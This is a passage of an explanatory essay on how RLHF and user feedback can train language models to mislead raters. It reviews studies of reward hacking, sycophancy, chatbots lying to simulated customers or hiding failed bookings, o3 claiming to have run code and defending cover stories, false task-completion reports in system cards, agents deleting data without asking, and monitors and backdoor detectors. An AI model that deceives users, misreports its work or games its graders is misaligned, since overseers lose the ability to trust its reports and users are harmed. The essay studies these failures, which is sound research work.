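The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give everyone in a queue the right change. The untrained model's program looked back one and two places in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model's program included this check and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong.

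Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On the RLHF-trained programming model, it did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the sabotaged model's internal activity reflects that it is writing bad code, while the RLHF-trained model has no information that its program is wrong.

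### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) critiques the study by Wen and colleagues. It appeared on LessWrong in December 2025 and then in the blog post track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper. Chandna and colleagues reran the published code for reading comprehension with the general reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning.

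This happened because the code gave both the general and the task-specific reward model the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Neither model could therefore distinguish a true account of the story from an invented one.

The policy received the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions couldn't be answered from the shortened stories. With the full stories, it answered 95% and 92% of them correctly. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would score about 56%. Correctness therefore had little room to improve under any reward, unless the wording of the options gave the answer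 away.

The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result, and they did not rerun the experiment.

They did fix the general reading-comprehension setting. The policy and the reward model both received the full story, which required Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that accepts longer texts. The policy now had to reason before answering, and the reward model's instructions explained the labels showing whether each quotation really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. (The curve recorded during training starts lower, at 36%,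 and ends at 70%.) Reward now rose together with accuracy.

### The reply

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen's team alongside the LessWrong version. The team wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the story from the reward model to simulate real raters who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. Earlier experiments on supervising AI had also used judges who could not read the whole story. The team explained the cut texts by saying that popular training software shortens long inputs and that many smaller AI companies, unlike the largest ones, can't afford to train on long texts.

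The team also defended the word "unintended". Nobody had instructed the models to deceive, shown them examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. The reward models' flaws also differed from the human evaluators' weaknesses, so the researchers had not simply trained the models to mislead the evaluators. They added that intentionality is a matter of degree.

Chandna and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that judges without the story had other help in the earlier experiments Wen's team cited, such as two debaters arguing against each other or a tool that verified quotations. The reward models in this study had neither.

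A commenter on the post objected that the paper had presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and that later papers had cited it as a natural example. The objection is fair, because Wen and colleagues wrote that misleading behaviour emerged under a "standard RLHF pipeline". In comparing their study with earlier work, they put an experiment with deliberately flawed rewards in the intended category. Unlike their rewards, that experiment's rewards steered models towards known kinds of misbehaviour, but their study still comes closer to that category if leaving out the story was a design choice.

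Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions the missing information, which is almost right. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader would reasonably have taken the table as shorthand.

### How much of the result survives

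The critique raises doubts about why the evaluators were misled and how often this would happen when a company trains a chatbot, but it doesn't undermine the human ratings themselves. The evaluators had the complete passage and still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. So a model that had learned to satisfy a judge without the passage could also mislead people who had it.

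The two flaws in the reading task affect the answer to that question differently. A reward model that cannot see the story is an extreme case of a rater judging a property it cannot observe. It can judge an argument only by how plausible it sounds, like a human rater who has no source and no time to find one. Ordinary reward models have no sources either, but they learn many facts in pretraining, and they normally receive any document a user pastes into the prompt. The reading task's set-up is therefore closer to questions about obscure facts or private records than to reading comprehension.

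The shortened story left out information the policy itself needed to answer, which is a separate problem from what raters can see. The policy had to choose A or B, with no option to abstain, so it could only guess and then argue for its guess. A real model often has more information than its rater, and an honest argument may then be easier to make convincing than a false one. Testing whether a hidden property alone is enough to teach a model to mislead raters would require giving the full story to the policy but not to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues tested only the repaired version, in which both had the full story, and a version in which neither did.

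In the second version, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but removed the story from the reward model and again shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but the pattern they call reward hacking, where the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to cause that pattern, although they write elsewhere that the hacking was "entirely due" to it. The result also suggests that the original finding depended on the older model or the older instructions, whose effects they did not separate. The labels for genuine quotations may also have mattered. If they remained in this run, the reward model could still detect invented quotations, the trained model's most effective trick in the original study.

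This test also can't show whether the wrong answers became more convincing. Guessing scores about 50% on two-option questions, so accuracy has little room to fall, and even in the original study it fell by less than two points. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted far more wrong answers, which can only be tested with human raters. Chandna and colleagues had a small academic computing budget, and each run used eight expensive processors for about three days. They examined one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

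The programming experiment is now the better evidence because its raters could run the code, its reward resembled what they did, and its known flaws are milder. But it involved ten students, and its reward came from two tests chosen to imitate raters, not from ratings. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid raters. I would not use the 24-point increase in false positives on reading comprehension to estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

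### Related experiments from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the human study by the end of 2026, but several groups have tested parts of the explanation with newer models and automated judges.

In the flawed reading task, the reward was close to pure persuasion because the judge could not check anything. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests that case by rewarding models only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. On a set of cases named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, a model facing stubborn listeners went from about one invented claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Two Qwen3 models also invented substantially more in conversations about house viewings and nutrition. Newer models can therefore learn to fabricate when they are rewarded only for changing a listener's belief, even though Chandna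 and colleagues' newer model did not show reward hacking without the story. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether raters create such a reward by accident, since persuasion was the explicit goal.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. This setup avoids the problem of missing text because the judge saw the whole problem and the model's written solution. However, the judge could solve only about two thirds of such problems itself. In the basic version of the training, accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With an even weaker judge, this happened sooner.

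So a judge that has all the information can still reward convincing mistakes if it isn't capable enough to find them. The early improvement shows that imperfect judgements can teach a model something useful before it starts exploiting their errors, but a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training. The judge was also an AI model that never learned from the experience, and it may miss different mistakes than a person would.

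Rubrics that omit criteria can have a similar effect, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training raised models' rubric scores, but their answers became less precise, relevant or concise, and AI judges that compared answers without the rubric preferred those from before training. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale when a weak AI grader applied the rubric in training, and by 0.95 with a strong one. Even the strong grader could not penalise faults that the rubric left out.

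The closest follow-up to the programming experiment found less to worry about. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 Python tasks, rewarding them either for passing the original tests, about three per task, or for passing about a hundred extra tests. The original tests let many bad programs through. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment, about 48% were genuinely wrong. (The others failed because of problems with the tests.)

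But the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps in any of the three model families, and the models already made the same kinds of errors before training. On new tasks, the models trained on the weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than those trained on the extra tests, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the tests.

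Zhang's result doesn't directly contradict that of Wen and colleagues. Their model was several times larger, their problems were much harder, and they had chosen the two easiest tests for each problem, so wrong programs had more chances to earn a reward. Zhang also didn't show the programs to people, so we don't know from this experiment whether wrong code became harder to recognise. The experiment does show that a reward with persistent errors need not make a model noticeably worse, at least when the model is small and training is short.

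## Advice rated before its consequences are known

A rater who scores advice to leave a steady job for a start-up is making a forecast, because the advice's value depends on whether the person follows it and how the new job turns out. The same advice could help one person and ruin another. Rating a program is different because the program is already right or wrong when the rater sees it, even if the rater cannot tell which.

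The advice can also bias that forecast. A glowing description of the start-up makes the reader more likely to resign and more confident that resigning will go well. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton, formalizes this and proposes hindsight feedback, in which the rater judges the advice only after seeing its real or simulated consequences. Here the rater can't see the decisive facts because they lie in the future, whereas in the partial-observation theorems of Lang and colleagues the hidden facts already exist when he gives his rating.

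### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at time $k$. The person's utility is what he gets out of the next $N$ steps:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the person does, $r$ is how much he values the result, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Let $z$ be his state of mind after the conversation, including everything he now believes. $EU(s,z)$ is his average utility if the world is really in state $s$ and he acts on $z$. Liang and colleagues define two values:

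$$\overrightarrow V(z)=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad \overleftarrow V(z)=\mathbb E_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight value $\overrightarrow V$ averages over the person's beliefs about the world, $b(\cdot\mid z)$. The hindsight value $\overleftarrow V$ averages over the predictions of a separate world model, $P^W$, in practice a language model that simulates what happens after each choice. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the person to a choice for which the world model predicts a better outcome.

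Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table listing eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask about them. His utility is −1 if he buys a product without the required feature and 0 if he buys nothing. If he buys a product with the feature, his utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid. Paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

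In one published example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Suppose the purchase has a utility of 1 if the television he picks has 8K and is the cheapest that does, and −1 otherwise. If he is 90% sure that it meets both conditions, he expects a utility of $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$, but the true utility is −1. An honest answer leads him to buy nothing, which has an expected and true utility of 0. He would therefore prefer the chatbot that lied when the conversation ends, but the honest one after he unpacks the television.

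### Satisfaction up, utility down

The main results come entirely from simulated raters. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, served as the customer, the rater and the world model. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose which store had given better service. With immediate feedback, it chose before learning anything about the purchase, while with "partial hindsight" it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

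Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller models as shop chatbots. They tried both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
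| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Only buying a product without a required feature scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers did this and would have been better off buying nothing. A newer model, Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern when recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

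In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, the model often had to guess because it lacked the information it needed. The shop chatbot had the whole table in its prompt and still learned to misstate it, presumably because the truth was often disappointing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines a similar shopping assistant in cases where the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or has no entry for it. It concludes that RLHF can make assistants more prone to disregard the truth.

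Some of the damage carried over to other tasks. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping. After hindsight training it was 58%.

### The study with human participants

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States use the trained chatbots. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both had been trained on ratings from the simulated customer. Participants received a shopping task with a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was calculated from these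 decisions.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what a company would see if it asked customers for a rating at the end of the chat, and it gives no reason to prefer either chatbot. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were correlated with their true utility (p = 0.0005). First ratings of the other chatbot were not significantly correlated with true utility (p = 0.47), so they had little value even for measuring how well that chatbot served people.

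The task took about five minutes and covered only ten scenarios, and participants spent none of their own money. The human data show that hindsight training beats immediate feedback. Because no participant used an untrained chatbot, only the simulations show that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse than it had been.

The simulations describe real customers only as well as Llama-3.1-70B imitates them. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios and 30 people for each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts. Comparing the model with the majority also doesn't show how much individual customers differ.

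### Whether the world model has to be accurate

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even if the AI's own world model supplies the outcomes and gets some of them wrong. Those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the customer's expectations. To test this, they used the small model they were training as the world model instead of Llama-3.1-70B. With PPO, utility reached 0.12 instead of 0.18, which is still far better than −0.71.

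This is weaker support than it seems, because the shop is easy to simulate. The simulation mainly has to predict whether a product has a feature, which the shop's table already lists, but no such table lists what would happen to someone who left a job.

The argument also overlooks that a chatbot can exploit a wrong world model. Suppose staying in the job is really worth 0.5 and leaving 0.2, but the world model has learned from too many success stories and puts leaving at 0.7. A chatbot trained on its simulations learns to recommend leaving. Training even rewards lying about the start-up if that makes more people resign, because each resignation gets a high simulated score. If the world model's estimates are never off by more than 0.1, the advice that scores best is at most 0.2 worse than the best possible advice. The world model's accuracy therefore still matters, although the chatbot no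 longer gains from optimism that doesn't change what people do.

The theorem in *RLHS* doesn't settle this, because it concerns how long the rater waits. If rewards range from $\underline r$ to $\bar r$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, out of a possible total of 10, but at most 0.05 after 50. The bound does not cover errors from a simulator that predicts the wrong events.

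*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation in which users rated a chatbot after experiencing the immediate effect of its advice but before experiencing the harm. The simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the harmful step. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

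A rater can also learn the true outcome of a choice without learning that a better option existed. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told him that only the $950 model did. He bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Its racks were adjustable, so nothing about the purchase showed him that the cheaper model had them too. Raters would catch this if they also learned about the products they hadn't bought, which Liang and colleagues tested under the name oracle hindsight. It aligned satisfaction with utility in the simulated shop, but in real life people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

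Sensible advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, and a person who lives through one outcome may blame the adviser. A simulator can run the same decision many times and average the results. If its probabilities are about right, that average is a better measure of the advice than the one real outcome.

### Training on users' thumbs

Williams and colleagues also studied the effects of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which companies can collect for free. They used language models to simulate the users and repeatedly updated Llama-3-8B, a safety-trained model, towards answers that earned a thumbs up. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging the habit.

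Most real users would probably not reward this, so the researchers reduced the share of users who would to 2%. The chatbot then behaved properly with the other 98% and encouraged only users whose background suggested they would approve. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model normally knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

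The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a task where the chatbot had learned to hide failed bookings, this stopped it from claiming success, but it began to talk users out of booking. The users were all simulated, and the researchers had picked situations where they expected problems.

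In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. (Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them more than is warranted.) *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

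The second account is more cautious about the cause. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that the thumbs ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

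Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions. But the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs up and down, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to earn.

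OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

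In its first account, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not repeat this in its 2 May list of changes. Measuring satisfaction over months would presumably catch flattery that people tire of, but it would be less useful for catching advice that harms people without their noticing.

### What people approve of and how they fare later

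Several experiments have since measured both how people rate flattering advice and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment measured intentions at the end of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether any relationships suffered.

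In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no assigned chatbot. The others discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. But those who used it reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

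In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who relied on such a comparison would choose the chatbot that did slightly worse on social satisfaction over three weeks.

A randomized trial at the UK AI Security Institute found that people readily follow a chatbot's advice but are no happier for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice.

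Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A rating based on how people felt at the end of the chat would therefore have favoured the hobby conversations, which had no lasting advantage. The fact that people follow advice does not show that it helps them either. People who followed advice about their problem reported greater improvements in wellbeing, but so did people in the hobby group who followed the chatbot's suggestions. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

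Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether the conversations helped at all. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, each person had only one conversation, and the researchers filtered out harmful answers. Luettgau and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that AI advice is generally safe.

Longer trials can isolate causes, but their fixed schedules make people drop out and use chatbots less naturally, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), an overview of such research. Only observing what people do leaves the cause unclear. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, discussed in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on people's outcomes. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because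 they were already struggling.

The largest set of real ratings comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to find conversations with its chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

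The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average interaction. This doesn't prove that users liked the risky part, since nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical users. But if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

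A reward model need not fully learn a preference for answers that take over the user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into giving such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not substantially raise or lower the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgement.

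Some of the rated conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted on the chatbot's wording or moral judgement, the share of thumbs up was well below average. This is partly because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, but it is also what one would expect if people change their verdict once they have seen the result. Elsewhere in the study, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives came back to complain, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

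But when the harm was a false belief, the share of thumbs up stayed above average. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the theories. For these people the advice was a credence good, meaning they couldn't judge its quality even after acting on it. They would probably have given it another thumbs up if asked a month later.

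## Work done by AI agents out of the rater's sight

When a rater judges an AI agent's work, unlike when he judges advice, the decisive events have already happened and a computer has usually recorded them. An agent asked to speed up a website may open dozens of files, run a hundred commands, abandon two approaches and finally change 30 lines. The log contains all of this, but the rater typically sees only a closing message of a few paragraphs, perhaps with the changed files.

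The agent writes that message itself, and its score depends on how the message reads. The rater can easily check a claim that the agent changed a setting by looking in the file, but the files look the same whether or not the agent tested the site in three browsers, as it might report. In the CUDA example, the agent had to suppress an error message to hide a failure, whereas an agent that writes its own report can leave the failure out.

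### Code that o3 could not have run

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an investigation of an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, so the researchers knew that any claim that it had run code was false. They used another AI model to hold many conversations with o3 that might provoke such claims, then searched the transcripts for them.

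o3 often claimed to have run Python code, and it defended the claim when the user questioned it. In one conversation it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro. In another it produced a large number that it had supposedly tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a slip in copying. Transluce found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the conversations were meant to provoke them, the results don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

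Transluce suggested several causes but could not test them, since it had no access to OpenAI's training process. Raters who can't check whether a model used a tool may reward it for a convincing claim that it did. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it lacks a tool. OpenAI may also have trained o3 with a code tool that was missing in the tests. A reasoning model works through a problem in a private text called a chain of thought, and o3 lost access to this text after each answer. When a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it had no record to consult and may have made up a plausible explanation, which would account for the cover stories.

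### False reports in OpenAI's own tests

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not this is intentional. To measure how often this happens, its researchers made tasks impossible, for instance by disabling a browsing tool or removing the image a question was about. The table gives the percentage of responses they classified as deceptive.

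| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47 | 17 |
| Browsing task with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Question about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks of the same kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The researchers had sabotaged the tasks themselves, so they knew that any report of success was false without reading the log. But this method only covers obstacles that someone thought to build in. On AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that have no proper answer, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases where it should decline to answer, compared with 44% for o3. This much smaller gain suggests that the training carried over only partly, although the benchmark also measures something slightly different.

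Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests for covert behaviour.

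OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims that the model had run tests it hadn't or that work was continuing in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention that it was missing ten times as often as Astra.

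These rates don't apply to ordinary use, which OpenAI studied separately by having an automated monitor read the chains of thought in a large set of typical ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, it caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% depends on how common deception was in that set, which OpenAI did not publish. If deception is rarer in real conversations, a larger share of the flags there will be false alarms.

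Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor found minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. It found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Not all the minor cases were false reports, but OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which may have improved its behaviour. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

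Asking an agent whether its report is true is a weak check. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 received a goal in its instructions and reported a false value in 3% of runs, or 21% when the instructions stressed the goal. In a follow-up audit, it stuck to the false value in 3% and 18% of all runs, respectively, so it corrected itself only occasionally. o3 was almost always honest on this test but more deceptive than GPT-5 on others, so a model's rate of false reports evidently depends a great deal on the situation.

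### What might cause the false reports

These tests show that models sometimes misreport their work, but the cause is still largely conjecture. OpenAI thinks that models may learn deception from their training text, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to trick fallible graders because a successful trick earns a high reward. GPT-5 improved after training that rewarded honest admissions, which fits the second explanation. But GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI published no results for a version without this training. Even if rewarding honesty reduces false reports, something other than a bad reward could have caused them.

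Instructions can also contribute to deception. When Apollo's instructions stressed the goal, GPT-5's deception usually followed explicit reasoning that the goal took priority over its normal behaviour. A developer could test whether raters' limited view contributes to false reports by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's raters would see only its final reports, while the second copy's raters would see what it had done. If the first copy made more false reports, the raters' limited view would be the likely cause.

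### Close grading of real work

An agent's report can also mislead when the agent has made an honest mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an example while testing whether models could do its own staff's work. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. Each score is the percentage of rubric items that the work met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

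Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up would need the data from the runs to discover that Astra's own settings had caused the result. Nothing suggests that Astra knew this, so a monitor that looks for dishonesty in its reasoning might well find none.

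Epoch's second round, in November 2026, gives some idea of what cheaper evaluation misses. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were about level on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees.

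Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models do worse on open-ended tasks that need judgement. This is probably why the index missed the difference. But a few tasks from one organisation are too few to establish how large such gaps usually are, and in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65%. Epoch also did not have hurried raters score the same work from the closing reports, so the 17 points measure the gap between benchmarks and careful grading, and ordinary raters' errors could be larger or smaller.

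For some work, such as an animation, the finished product shows the client most of what they care about. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's finished freelance project with a professional's version. These raters judged the work of Claude Fable 5 to be at least as good in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was launched. The index covers animation, but it also covers data analysis, where a chart can look just as good if the agent dropped half of the data to make it.

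### Reading the log, or part of it

The log is better evidence than the closing report because the software around the agent records the commands and their results. If an agent claims that all tests passed, a rater can search for the test command and read its output. This takes a minute or two and requires little expertise, so it would make sense to attach that output to the report automatically. But code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

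Reading whole logs takes far longer. At only ten minutes each, the 54,218 Codex tasks would take one person about 9,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The reader would also have to understand the commands. A contractor without that knowledge could scroll past Astra's output limit without realising it had ruined the experiment.

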